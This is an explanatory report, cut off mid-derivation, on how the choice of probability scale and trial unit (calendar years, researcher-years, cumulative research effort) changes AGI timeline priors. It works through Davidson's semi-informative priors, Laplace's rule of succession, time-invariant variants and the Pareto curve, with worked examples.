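# How the choice of scale and trial unit changes AI timeline priors

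## What a timeline prior is, and where scale and unit enter

A timeline prior is a probability distribution over the date when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which a forecaster sets before looking at detailed evidence about current AI systems. A forecaster who starts with a 5% probability of AGI in the next fifteen years can then ask whether the state of the art justifies raising or lowering it. This report uses the definition of AGI from Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021): computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost.

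Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 in several ways. His central estimate was 4% when he counted calendar years of research, 8% when he counted research effort, and 15% when he counted the computation behind the largest AI systems, though part of that last rise comes from starting the count later. All three calculations use the same track record, in which nobody had built AGI by 2020. He changed the unit of counting and, less visibly, the scale on which he spread his uncertainty. Explaining the nearly fourfold difference takes some basic probability theory, starting with the phrase "equally likely".

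### "Equally likely" on two scales

Suppose a forecaster knows only that a project will take between 1 and 10,000 units of work. She might treat every amount as equally likely. This uniform distribution gives about 1% probability to amounts below 100, because they make up about 1% of the range. But she could just as well treat each order of magnitude (factor of ten) as equally likely. This log-uniform distribution gives 50% probability to amounts below 100, because they cover two of the four orders of magnitude.

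| Work the project needs | Uniform | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.09% | 25% |
| 10 to 100 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9% | 25% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 90% | 25% |

Choosing either distribution means making an assumption about the project's size, even if the choice is meant to express ignorance. Anyone who picks the uniform distribution is 90% sure that the project needs more than 1,000 units, which is quite a strong opinion. Under the log-uniform distribution, a project of fewer than 10 units is as likely as one of more than 1,000.

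The gap between the two distributions remains after the team observes failures. Say the team has put in 100 units without success and is about to put in 100 more. On the uniform distribution, the chance of success in the second hundred is 100 out of the remaining 9,900, or 1%. On the log-uniform distribution, two orders of magnitude remain, and doubling the work from 100 to 200 covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the chance is 15%. Both calculations use the same record of failure, so to prefer one of them, the forecaster needs a view about how work turns into success.

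### Laplace's rule and the 20% estimate

A timeline prior can also start from the chance of success per attempt. The standard tool comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. Using the fraction of past successes as the probability would make her certain after three sunrises, which is unreasonable. It would also imply that AGI has no chance of ever arriving after any number of years without it.

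Laplace's rule of succession can be applied to AI timelines by treating each year of AI research as a trial, meaning one chance of producing AGI. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown success probability *p*, with belief about *p* spread uniformly between 0 and 1. For any given *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Integrating this over *p* from 0 to 1 gives the average probability, 1/(*n* + 1). Likewise, the average probability of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is the second average divided by the first, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

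Now put in the history. Most accounts date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes 64 failed years by the start of 2020. The chance of success in the following year is then 1/66. For the 16 years up to 2036, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson gets the same 20% and does not believe it.

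He objects that the rule, before any failures have been observed, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. A forecast that starts far too high will still be too high after 64 years without success, because those failures are the only thing that lowers it.

The problem is again the scale. A uniform distribution over *p* assigns only 1% probability to values below 1 in 100. A forecaster who adopts it is therefore 99% confident, before any experiment, that AGI has a better than 1-in-100 chance of arriving each year. Yet lower values, such as 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000, seem plausible for a hard technology.

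### The first-trial probability

Davidson corrects Laplace's rule by letting the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, which is the prior probability that the first trial produces AGI. Laplace's rule sets this at 1/2. Davidson's central value for a trial of one calendar year is 1/300, which he reached by comparing AGI with other kinds of research goal.

The easiest way to see how this changes the arithmetic is to think of imaginary observations. Laplace's rule works as if, before the real record began, the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure. After *n* real failures there is one success among *n* + 2 observations, hence 1/(*n* + 2). To start from a lower probability, keep the one imaginary success (a "virtual success") and add more imaginary failures. Call their number *b*. The first-trial probability is then 1/(*b* + 1), which rearranges to

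*b* = 1/(first-trial probability) − 1

A first-trial probability of 1/2 gives *b* = 1, which is Laplace's case, and 1/300 gives *b* = 299. The prior belief about *p* is a probability distribution with density proportional to (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1), which is flat when *b* = 1 and concentrates more near zero as *b* grows.

After *n* real failures, the next trial fails with probability (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). If it does, the following one fails with probability (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2), and so on. The chance that all of the next *m* trials fail is the product

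(*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1) × (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2) × … × (*b* + *n* + *m* − 1)/(*b* + *n* + *m*)

Each denominator cancels against the numerator that comes after it. Only the first numerator and the last denominator are left, so the product is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *m*), and the chance of AGI somewhere in the next *m* trials is

**m / (b + n + m)**

With *b* = 1, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this is 16/81, the 20% from before. With *b* = 299, it is 16/379, or 4.2%, which is the 4% for calendar years.

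Before work begins, *b* is the forecaster's median estimate of the number of trials AGI will take, because *n* is then zero and the chance of success within the first *b* trials is *b*/(*b* + *b*), or one half. A forecaster who chooses 1/300 would therefore have given even odds in 1956 of AGI within 299 years. After *n* failures the median remaining wait is *b* + *n*, so each failed year lengthens that wait by one year. The distribution also has a long tail. With *b* = 299, a third of the probability lies beyond 600 years of effort.

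The 64 failures matter little when *b* is large. They lower the chance of AGI in a 16-year stretch from 16/315, or 5.1%, to 4.2%, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 94% to 20%. A person who thought from the start that AGI would take centuries has no reason to be surprised by its absence after six decades. This is why Davidson concludes that the lack of AGI so far is weak evidence against its arrival by 2036, and that a forecast much below 5% has to come from initial pessimism (or from evidence that his method leaves out).

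### How fast belief should fall

The formula above assumes one virtual success, but that number is also a choice, and it determines how quickly the estimated chance per trial falls with each failure. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). A larger *v* describes a forecaster who was more confident about how hard AGI would be, and who therefore lowers their estimate less after each failure.

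Davidson chooses *v*, the number of virtual successes, by judging which updates seem reasonable. Suppose a forecaster starts with a yearly probability of 1/100. With *v* = 0.1, 50 years of failure lower her estimate to 1/600, which is too large a drop because 50 failures are not very surprising at those odds. With *v* = 10, 100 failures lower it only to 1/110, which is too small a drop because 100 failures should be somewhat surprising. With *v* = 1, the same 100 failures lower it to 1/200. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. This is an intuitive judgment, but it has little effect on the result. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, reducing *v* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. The first-trial probability has a much larger effect, since moving it across the range he finds plausible, from 1/1000 to 1/100, raises the result from 1.5% to 8.9%.

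Treating AI research as a series of trials with a fixed chance of success is unrealistic, as Davidson concedes. Progress builds on earlier progress, and AGI may need several steps in order. He defends the trials as a convenient way to generate a distribution over the total time or effort needed, and argues that the inputs to the distribution matter more than its shape. As a check, he built models in which researchers must complete a sequence of steps. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. He tried only a few kinds of sequence, so the check is partial, and a factor of two is still as large as the difference between his results for years and for research effort.

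The trial unit, the input in which a forecaster counts trials, affects all three quantities in the formula: how many failures there have been, how many trials the years to 2036 will hold, and what *b* should be. Davidson expected research effort and compute to grow fast up to 2036, so the same 16 years contain more chances of success in those units. The scale depends on how big a step in the input he counts as one trial. For research effort, it is linear if each additional researcher-year is a trial, and logarithmic if each 1% increase in the running total is. He chose percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI would take.

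### Counting trials, or estimating a requirement

Another family of models doesn't use trials. The forecaster puts a probability distribution directly on the compute requirement, the unknown amount of training computation that would be enough, and then estimates when a developer could afford that much. The main example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. She estimated how much computation training would take with the algorithms of 2020, using the human brain and its evolution as guides. She then projected how better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets would make training affordable.

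An example with invented numbers shows how scale affects a prior. Suppose the requirement is log-uniform between 10²⁵ and 10³⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), so that each order of magnitude has 10% of the probability. If the largest affordable training run grows from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP in some decade, that decade receives 20%. If the prior is instead uniform over the number of FLOP, the decade receives only about one part in a million. The linear scale puts about 90% of the probability in the last order of magnitude, so this hundredfold increase in training compute barely changes the forecast.

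Open Philanthropy sponsored both reports, but for different purposes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, it asked Cotra to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, and her answer was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Cotra writes that the project grew out of discussions with two of the foundation's technical advisers, AI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though the conclusions are her own. She released the report as a draft in 2020 to gather feedback and let others build on it. Its median date was near 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls that date no longer plausible and notes that Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022.

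Davidson published in March 2021 and deliberately set aside most of what Cotra relied on. He imagined a person isolated since 1956 who learned each year only how much time, labour and computation had gone into AI research, and whether AGI existed yet. He then asked what that person should have believed by 2021 about when AGI would arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes this as an outside view, based on comparisons with similar technologies, and Cotra's as an inside view, based on how AI development works. The two approaches are not fully separate, because Davidson used projections of computing prices and spending from Cotra's draft in his own compute-based estimate.

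Their targets differ too. Davidson defines AGI by what programs can do and at what cost, and a collection of narrower systems working together would count. Cotra asked about a single "transformative model", which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains as one whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Either could come first, because a system might transform the economy while still failing at some cognitive tasks, and programs that match people at everything might spread slowly because of regulation or caution. Davidson chose the year 2036 to compare his estimate with one that Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, made in 2016. But Davidson estimated the chance of AGI, while Karnofsky gave a better than 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

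## Counting calendar years, and making the size of a trial irrelevant

A forecaster who treats each year as a trial could use months instead, or she could count the work that researchers did. Switching to months should not change her forecast, because 64 years and 768 months are the same stretch of history. Counting researchers' work should change it, since that adds information about how fast the field grew.

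Davidson calls a change in the definition of a trial trivial if it preserves the ratio between the numbers of trials in any two periods. The years from 1956 to 2020 contain four times as many trials as the years from 2020 to 2036, whether a trial lasts a year, a month or ten minutes. Now suppose (with invented numbers) that ten people work on AI throughout the first period and forty throughout the second. Each period then contains 640 researcher-years, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1. Counting researcher-years therefore changes the trial unit, and the forecaster should expect a different answer.

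### Where Laplace's rule depends on trial size

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, however long that trial is. Someone who used the rule in 1956 with monthly trials would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a month. Her forecast for the first ten years of effort therefore depends on how many trials she divides them into.

| Length of a trial | Trials in ten years | AGI in the first ten years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
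|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 5 | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 10 | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 120 | 99% | 20.0% |

The last column barely changes because by 2020 the record contains dozens or hundreds of real failures, so it hardly matters whether the one imaginary failure in Laplace's rule represents one month or two years. Choosing years instead of months therefore has almost nothing to do with why the 20% forecast is too high.

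Trial size matters more when the record is short, as the ten-year column shows. It also matters when a forecaster judges the rule by its past performance. The rule gave 64 years without AGI a 1-in-65 chance with yearly trials and a 1-in-769 chance with monthly trials, so the monthly version looks about twelve times worse for no good reason. Trial size also matters a great deal if she replaces the even odds on the first trial with a lower probability. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 if a trial is a year, but 192/(299 + 768 + 192), or 15%, if a trial is a month.

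### Fixing the probability over a stretch of time

To fix this, Davidson first chooses a probability for some stretch of time, then calculates the first-trial probability from it. His example is a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years of effort.

Before any failures, the general formula gives the chance of success in the first *m* trials as *m*/(*b* + *m*). Call the chosen probability *q*. Setting the two equal and solving for *b* gives

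*b* = *m*(1 − *q*)/*q*

With yearly trials *m* is 20, so *b* is 20 × 0.9/0.1, or 180. With monthly trials *m* is 240 and *b* is 2,160. The first-trial probabilities are now 1/181 for a year and 1/2,161 for a month, and the forecasts for 2020 to 2036 are:

- Yearly trials: 16/(180 + 64 + 16) = 16/260 ≈ 6.2%
- Monthly trials: 192/(2,160 + 768 + 192) = 192/3,120 ≈ 6.2%

Multiplying the numerator and denominator of the yearly fraction by twelve gives the monthly fraction, so the two are equal. Both correspond to someone in 1956 giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 180 years.

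The match is exact when there is one virtual success. With other values, small differences remain, but Davidson finds that they don't affect the first two significant figures as long as there are more than five trials before the present and more than five between now and the target date. His own calculations use much smaller trials than this requires. He grants that a continuous model would be cleaner in theory, but says he kept separate trials because they are easier to explain.

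The repair still leaves the forecaster to choose which period to set a probability for. With one virtual success, the probability for any one period determines the whole curve. A 10% chance in the first 20 years implies a 36% chance in the first 100. If she instead thinks 25% is right for the first 100 years, the chance in the first 20 is about 6%. When her intuitions about short and long periods don't fit the same curve, she has to decide which she trusts more.

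### Where 1/300 comes from

The 10% was only an example. For his actual estimate, Davidson looked at four reference classes, meaning groups of past or present projects that resemble AGI in some respect. He estimated the yearly chance of success each class implied, then weighed the estimates by relevance. He thinks the arguments from all four classes are fairly weak.

The class Davidson trusts most contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Using that median directly would make *b* equal to 75 and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 16/155, or 10%. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that never succeeded, and AGI may be harder than most of the technologies listed. Davidson therefore uses a 50% chance within 50 years (a first-trial probability of about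 1/50) as his optimistic estimate and 25% within a century (1/300) as his conservative one. He also sets a floor of 1/3000, or a 3% chance in the first century, because a lower value would make it nearly certain that a well-funded field fails to reach one of its central aims in a hundred years of trying.

The next class is a check on the method. If this kind of reasoning gives AGI a decent chance, it should do the same for other technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, and the total number of arrivals it predicts should be plausible. Davidson supposes that there are ten such technologies with transformative potential and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a ten-year period, from which he derives a ceiling of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. If he expects fewer than 0.25, the ceiling drops to 1/300. These figures fit technologies that people have tried and failed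 to build for about a century. Half an arrival in 100 technology-years is a rate of 1 in 200, and a first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to that rate after 100 failures. Davidson considers the check highly relevant in principle but gives the numbers very little weight, since it is hard to say which technologies belong among the ten.

Davidson also considers technologies that transformed work and society. AGI can't be more likely to arrive in a given year than a transformative technology of any kind, so the historical frequency of such technologies gives an upper bound. He assumes that there have been two, makes the chance in any year proportional to that year's technological progress, and gets an annual probability of 1/130. Two is a very small sample, and he acknowledges that the true number of developments with an impact like AGI's may be zero.

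The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for AI forecasting, found that a notable open conjecture has about a 1-in-170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. But Davidson ranks this class last because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

Each of these constraints translates directly into a forecast, using one virtual success and a count that starts in 1956.

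| First-trial probability | What points to it | AGI in the first 100 years | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Optimistic reading of ambitious technologies | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | Ceiling from technologies under development; top of Davidson's range | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/130 | Ceiling from transformative technologies | 44% | 7.7% |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | 37% | 6.4% |
| 1/300 | Conservative reading of ambitious technologies; Davidson's central value | 25% | 4.2% |
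| 1/1000 | Bottom of Davidson's range | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | Floor from ambitious technologies | 3.2% | 0.52% |

Davidson chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, leaning towards the upper end, without using a formula to combine the classes. He wrote that if he had to pick a number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". (Epoch AI gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his result by 2036.) He said a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction, enough to cover nearly the whole range.

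Most of the constraints in the table are above 1/300, so it seems a cautious choice. The bottom of the range, 1/1000, isn't based on any particular reference class. The reasons to go lower are the doubts about selection and the classes that Davidson didn't work through. His reviewers suggested some, including very old ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. People pursued some of these for centuries and made no progress, so a forecaster who found them a good comparison would start well below 1/300. Davidson would reply that no serious scientific field has had them as a central aim. That is true of most of them, and the whole estimate depends on this distinction.

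### Doing without trials

Another way to deal with trial size is to drop trials and treat time as continuous. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain the problem with an imaginary region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial, and Laplace's rule gives her a 2/3 chance of another decade without one. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. If the decade is divided into *N* trials, the answer is (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1), which approaches 1/2 as *N* grows.

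Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. If an event has happened *S* times in a fixed observation period of length *T*, their formula for the chance that it doesn't happen in a further period *t* is

(1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1)

For AGI, *S* is zero, *T* is 64 years and *t* is 16 years. The chance of no AGI by 2036 is 1/(1 + 16/64), or 80%, which leaves 20% for AGI. The last column of the Laplace table was approaching this figure. The time-invariant rule removes the dependence on trial size, but its estimate is still optimistic.

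Sevilla and Erdil start from the unknown rate at which events arrive, and require a prior that has the same form whether one measures the rate per month or per year. Only a density proportional to 1/rate meets this requirement. It gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, so it is again uniform on a log scale. But when no event has happened yet, this prior puts so much weight on rates close to zero that the formula gives a 100% chance of continued failure. To fix this, they add one virtual success, which multiplies the density by the rate. The result is a constant, so the prior is now uniform over rates and gives slow rates very little weight compared with fast ones.

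Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely. They write that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait, and that a prior informed by background knowledge, like Davidson's, is then better. AGI in 1957 was such a case, and with one failed year on record, their formula gives a 91% chance of success in the next ten years. They also warn against using the rule to forecast over a period much longer than the record, which would rule out the 1957 calculation but not the one for 2036.

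The same curve had appeared in AI forecasting nearly a decade earlier. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) proposed a Pareto distribution, a long-tailed curve in which the chance of waiting longer than *x* is (*T*/*x*)^α, where *T* is the time already passed and α sets how fast that chance falls as *x* grows. If *x* = *T* + *t* and α = 1, the chance of continued failure is *T*/(*T* + *t*), which is the time-invariant rule for an event that has never happened. Davidson found in simulations that α has the same effect as the number of virtual successes. Reducing α from 1 to 0.5 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 20% to 11%.

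*New Paper*, an announcement from MIRI, the research institute where Fallenstein was an associate, explains that Fallenstein and Mennen wanted to predict when people would get a clear idea of how much work remained, however, not when AGI would arrive. In their metaphor, this is when the plane starts to taxi, and AGI is the take-off. That moment comes before AGI, perhaps long before, so anyone who uses their curve to predict AGI's arrival is applying it to a different event.

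Davidson objects that the Pareto curve is implausible near the start. It always gives the same chance of success during the next doubling of elapsed time, so if 30 failed years leave even odds of success in the next 30, one failed year leaves even odds of success in the next one. He thinks this is reasonable very late, when a long record of failure has become the main reason for doubt, but in a field's second year it is as implausible as Laplace's even odds of success in the first.

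His own formula differs from the Pareto curve with α = 1 only by the term *b*, the median wait that the forecaster expected at the outset. After thousands more years of failure, *b* would be negligible and the two curves would merge, but after 64 years a *b* of 299 makes up most of the denominator. The mathematics can't determine *b*, so the forecaster has to estimate it from something like the reference classes, even though they are weak.

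Sevilla and Erdil describe another proposal, by Jonas Moss, to pick a natural unit of time, apply Laplace's flat prior to it, and convert the result to any other trial size. The conversion makes the answers consistent, but they still depend on the natural unit. Someone who takes that unit to be a day for AGI gives it even odds of arriving on the first day, while someone who prefers a decade gives it even odds of arriving within ten years. The choice of unit therefore implicitly shapes the prior, as *b* does explicitly in Davidson's version.

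### What a count of years assumes

A prior that doesn't depend on trial size can still depend on the choice to count time. The time-invariant rule uses only the ratio *t*/*T*, which stays the same when years are converted to months because both values are multiplied by twelve. Switching to researcher-years can change the ratio, because each year is multiplied by the number of people working in it, which varies. In the invented case of ten researchers before 2020 and forty after, *t* and *T* are both 640 researcher-years, so the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20% when counting calendar years.

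Davidson ran this kind of test on Laplace's original rule, using estimates for the real field. Counting individual researcher-years raised the result from 20% to 71%. He warns that neither number is trustworthy, because both start from even odds on the first trial, but the gap between them still shows how much the result can depend on the unit when trial size no longer matters.

Davidson defines a calendar-year trial as one year of sustained AI research, so a year in which nobody worked on AI would not count. Each year of research counts as one trial, whether ten people worked on AI or ten thousand, and however much computing power they had. Under this assumption, the estimated chance of success can only fall as failures accumulate. It starts at 1/300 for the first year and falls to 1/364 by 2020, because the forecaster has learned from 64 failures and cannot account for the later attempts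 being bigger.

A commenter on the forum post *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* objects that technology presumably improves over time, which should make AGI more and more likely. The objection is good if people and machines drive progress. It has less force if progress is limited by something that more people can't speed up, such as ideas that have to come one after another and each take time to mature. A forecaster who counts years is in effect assuming the second case, or else she doesn't know how the inputs affect progress and prefers to leave them out.

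Leaving them out has a limited effect, though. Historical records are far more reliable on how many years a technology took than on how much labour went into it, so Davidson's reference classes are also measured in years. He assumes that research fields normally grow, so a yearly rate taken from them already allows for ordinary growth. It does not account for any difference between their growth and that of AI research.

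## Counting research effort instead of years

A handful of people worked on AI in 1956, while more than 22,000 published research on it in 2019. A forecaster who thinks researchers drive progress will want to count researchers instead of years. She then has to decide how much one more researcher adds when thousands are already working, and how much one more year of work adds after decades of it.

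### Three ways to count researchers

Davidson compared three units. The raw unit is one researcher-year, the work one person does in a year. Each researcher adds one trial a year, regardless of how many colleagues they have or how much research came before, so there are no diminishing returns.

With the headcount unit, each trial is a 1% increase in the number of researchers active within a year, so the number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of that year's headcount. A year with 100 researchers has twice as many trials as a year with ten, rather than ten times as many. The count restarts every January, so returns diminish within a year but not from one year to the next.

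Davidson prefers the cumulative unit, which defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. After 1,000 researcher-years, the next trial takes 10 more, and after 100,000 it takes 1,000 more. Returns to research therefore diminish both within a year and from one year to the next.

Suppose a field can have 1,000 people for one year or ten people for a century. Under the raw unit, either plan counts as 1,000 trials. The plans also count equally under the cumulative unit, because both add 1,000 researcher-years to the total. Under the headcount unit, the one-year plan counts as 694 trials and the century plan as about 23,000. Davidson chose the cumulative unit but lists as a weakness that it leaves out any benefit of spreading research over time, such as the chance to build on last year's results.

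The units differ most when a field grows exponentially. Take an invented field that starts with ten researchers and grows by 11% a year.

| | Raw | Headcount | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials per year at the start | 10 | 231 | 10.5 |
| Trials per year after 64 years | 8,000 | 900 | 10.5 |
| Trials per year after 80 years | 42,000 | 1,070 | 10.5 |
| Trials in the last 16 years for each trial in the first 64 | 4.3 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

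The bottom row matters most, because the forecaster can adjust the first-trial probability to suit any number of trials but can't change the ratio of trials between two periods. With the raw unit, the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 would contain over four times as many trials as the field's history up to 2020. With the headcount unit, the yearly number of trials rises in a straight line, and each new year eventually has about twice as many as the average past year. With the cumulative unit, the yearly number stays constant, so the ratio is 16/64, as it is for calendar years.

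That last result holds only if the field has already done some research when the count starts. Otherwise its first researchers would multiply the total by an enormous factor. Epoch AI points out that counting from zero would seem to make AGI infinitely likely in the first researcher-year. Davidson assumes that by 1956 the stock of earlier work was already growing at the same rate as the number of researchers.

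### Deriving the cumulative unit

Davidson justifies his choice with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *L* *A*^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, perhaps by giving them better tools. If it is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder, perhaps because the easy ideas have already been found.

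Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *δLA*^(φ − 1). If φ were 1, this would be *δL*, and doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. But Davidson cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others showing that the number of researchers rose exponentially during the twentieth century while technology grew at a roughly constant rate. Jones concluded that φ is below 1, and Davidson follows him.

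The next step is to find how *A* depends on the total research so far. Collect the terms in *A* on one side:

*A*^(−φ) d*A* = *δ* *L* d*t*

Now integrate from the distant past to the present. The number of researchers added up over time is the total number of researcher-years, *R*, so

*A*^(1 − φ) / (1 − φ) = *δR*

Solving for *A* gives

*A* = *k* *R*^*m*, where *m* = 1/(1 − φ) and *k* is a constant

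Because φ is below 1, *m* is positive. A 1% increase in *R* therefore multiplies *A* by 1.01^*m*, whether the field has done a thousand researcher-years or a million. If φ is 0.5, *m* is 2 and each 1% increase in *R* raises the level of technology by 2.01%.

Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Since each 1% rise in *R* always produces the same percentage rise in *A*, a 1% rise in *R*, the cumulative unit, must also have a constant chance of producing AGI.

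The forecaster doesn't need to know φ. A different value changes how many 1% steps in technology fit into a 1% step in research, but the first-trial probability changes to offset this. The forecaster also doesn't need to know how much work researchers duplicate. Davidson notes that if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the useful research they do, this slows AI and other fields alike, and his method uses only the comparison between them.

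### The premise is a choice of scale

The logarithmic scale comes from the premise that equal percentage steps in technology, *A*, are equally promising. Jones's equation alone can't justify the scale, because it relates research to technology but doesn't specify how much technology AGI needs. Under the power law *A* = *kR*^*m*, equal ratios of technology correspond to equal ratios of research, so a forecaster who assumes a logarithmic scale for *A* gets one for *R* as well.

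The forecaster could instead have assumed that each absolute increase in *A* has the same chance. If φ is 0, technology is proportional to total research, so the trial unit is the raw researcher-year. If φ is 0.5, technology grows with the square of total research, so each researcher-year has a higher chance than the one before. On the linear scale, then, she does need to know φ.

The raw unit also follows if we keep the percentage premise and set φ to exactly 1. Each researcher-year would then raise technology by the same percentage. Davidson rejects this because no evidence supports φ = 1, and even a slightly smaller value would bring back the cumulative unit.

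One of his several reasons for rejecting the linear premise is that it implies each further 1% of progress is more likely to produce AGI than the last 1%, since it is a bigger absolute step. His impression is that striking breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each further 1%. This is a weak argument on its own, because nobody has an agreed measure of *A* for AI or a count of breakthroughs per 1% of progress.

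His main reason is that the linear premise makes the forecaster too sure how much effort AGI will take. With the raw unit and one virtual success, the chance of success within *R* researcher-years is *R*/(*b* + *R*). This reaches 10% at *b*/9 and 90% at 9*b*, so four-fifths of the probability lies within a factor of 81, or just under two orders of magnitude. Changing *b* moves this range without making it wider. In a field that grows by 11% a year, the middle half of the probability falls within 21 years. Davidson thinks nobody in 1956 could have justified such a confident forecast.

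This argument is persuasive for someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of the research effort AGI requires. A forecaster with independent evidence that AGI takes between 100,000 and 10 million researcher-years would have good reason to use the raw unit, but Davidson's method deliberately leaves out the evidence that might support such a range.

The logarithmic scale can be criticised for the opposite fault. Once Davidson's central first-trial probability is converted to the cumulative unit, four-fifths of the probability is spread over nearly 50 orders of magnitude of effort. If AI began with ten researchers and about 100 researcher-years of work already done, a third of the probability lies above ten trillion researcher-years, or ten billion people working for a thousand years. It is hard to believe anyone has a considered opinion about amounts that large. In practice, this part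 of the distribution works as a probability that AGI is out of reach.

### How far the two scales disagree

Suppose AI research has grown exponentially for so long that the initial *b* hardly matters. On the raw unit, the chance of success in the next 16 years is then the share of all research up to that date that falls within those years. If the field grows at rate *g*, today's total is (1 + *g*)^−16 of the total 16 years from now, so the chance is

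1 − (1 + *g*)^−16

At 11% growth, this is 81%. The formula doesn't depend on how long the field has been failing, because a longer record increases past research and the research still to come in the same proportion.

On the cumulative unit, a field that grows at a constant rate adds a constant number of trials a year, *c*. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next 16 is 16*c*/(*b* + 80*c*). This chance can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast the field grows.

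| Failed years so far | Raw unit, 11% growth | Cumulative unit, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 81% | 20% |
| 200 | 81% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 1.6% |

Davidson considers the raw unit unreasonable because a forecaster who used it would remain just as optimistic after a million years of growing effort without AGI.

His calculations with Laplace's rule show a similar gap, with a 14% chance of AGI by 2036 for the cumulative unit and 71% for the raw unit. Both numbers follow from a field that grows by 8% a year and a count that begins after its first year of work. The 14% is below the 20% for calendar years because a field this young multiplies its total work many times over in its first decade, and each increase counts as a failed trial. Starting with a larger stock of earlier work, as Davidson does in his main calculation, removes this effect.

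If the first trial has more sensible odds than Laplace's, the raw unit doesn't always give a higher forecast. Suppose the forecaster sets *b* to give AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years, as in Davidson's conservative reading of past technologies, and expects the field to grow by 11% a year throughout.

| Period, given no AGI before it | Raw unit | Cumulative unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2036 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
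| 2056 to 2072 | 52% | 3.9% |
| 2072 to 2088 | 73% | 3.7% |

The raw unit gives the lower forecast for 2036. Most of the first century's researcher-years come near its end, so most of the 25% probability falls there too. After that, the chance climbs towards 81% and levels off. The linear scale mainly concentrates the probability in a few decades, and the choice of *b* determines which ones.

### Expected and actual growth

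If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in cumulative research, a field that grows at a constant rate has the same number of trials every year, as it would if the forecaster counted years. Switching from years to research therefore changes her forecast only if AI research grows faster or slower than she had assumed. Davidson uses this relationship to set the first-trial probability.

His 1/300 per calendar year already allows for ordinary growth, so he needs a figure for how fast research fields ordinarily grow. He lacks data on the average for the technologies in his reference classes, which would be ideal, so he uses 4.3% a year. Bloom and his co-authors found that the effective number of researchers in the United States grew at this rate between 1930 and 2014. If AI research had also grown at this rate, the forecast should be the same as before.

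A year of 4.3% growth thus counts as one year-equivalent trial, meaning that it gets the same chance of success as one calendar year in the original model. A year of faster growth contains more of the same percentage steps. If the expected rate is *e* and the actual rate is *a*, each year counts as

*r* = ln(1 + *a*) / ln(1 + *e*)

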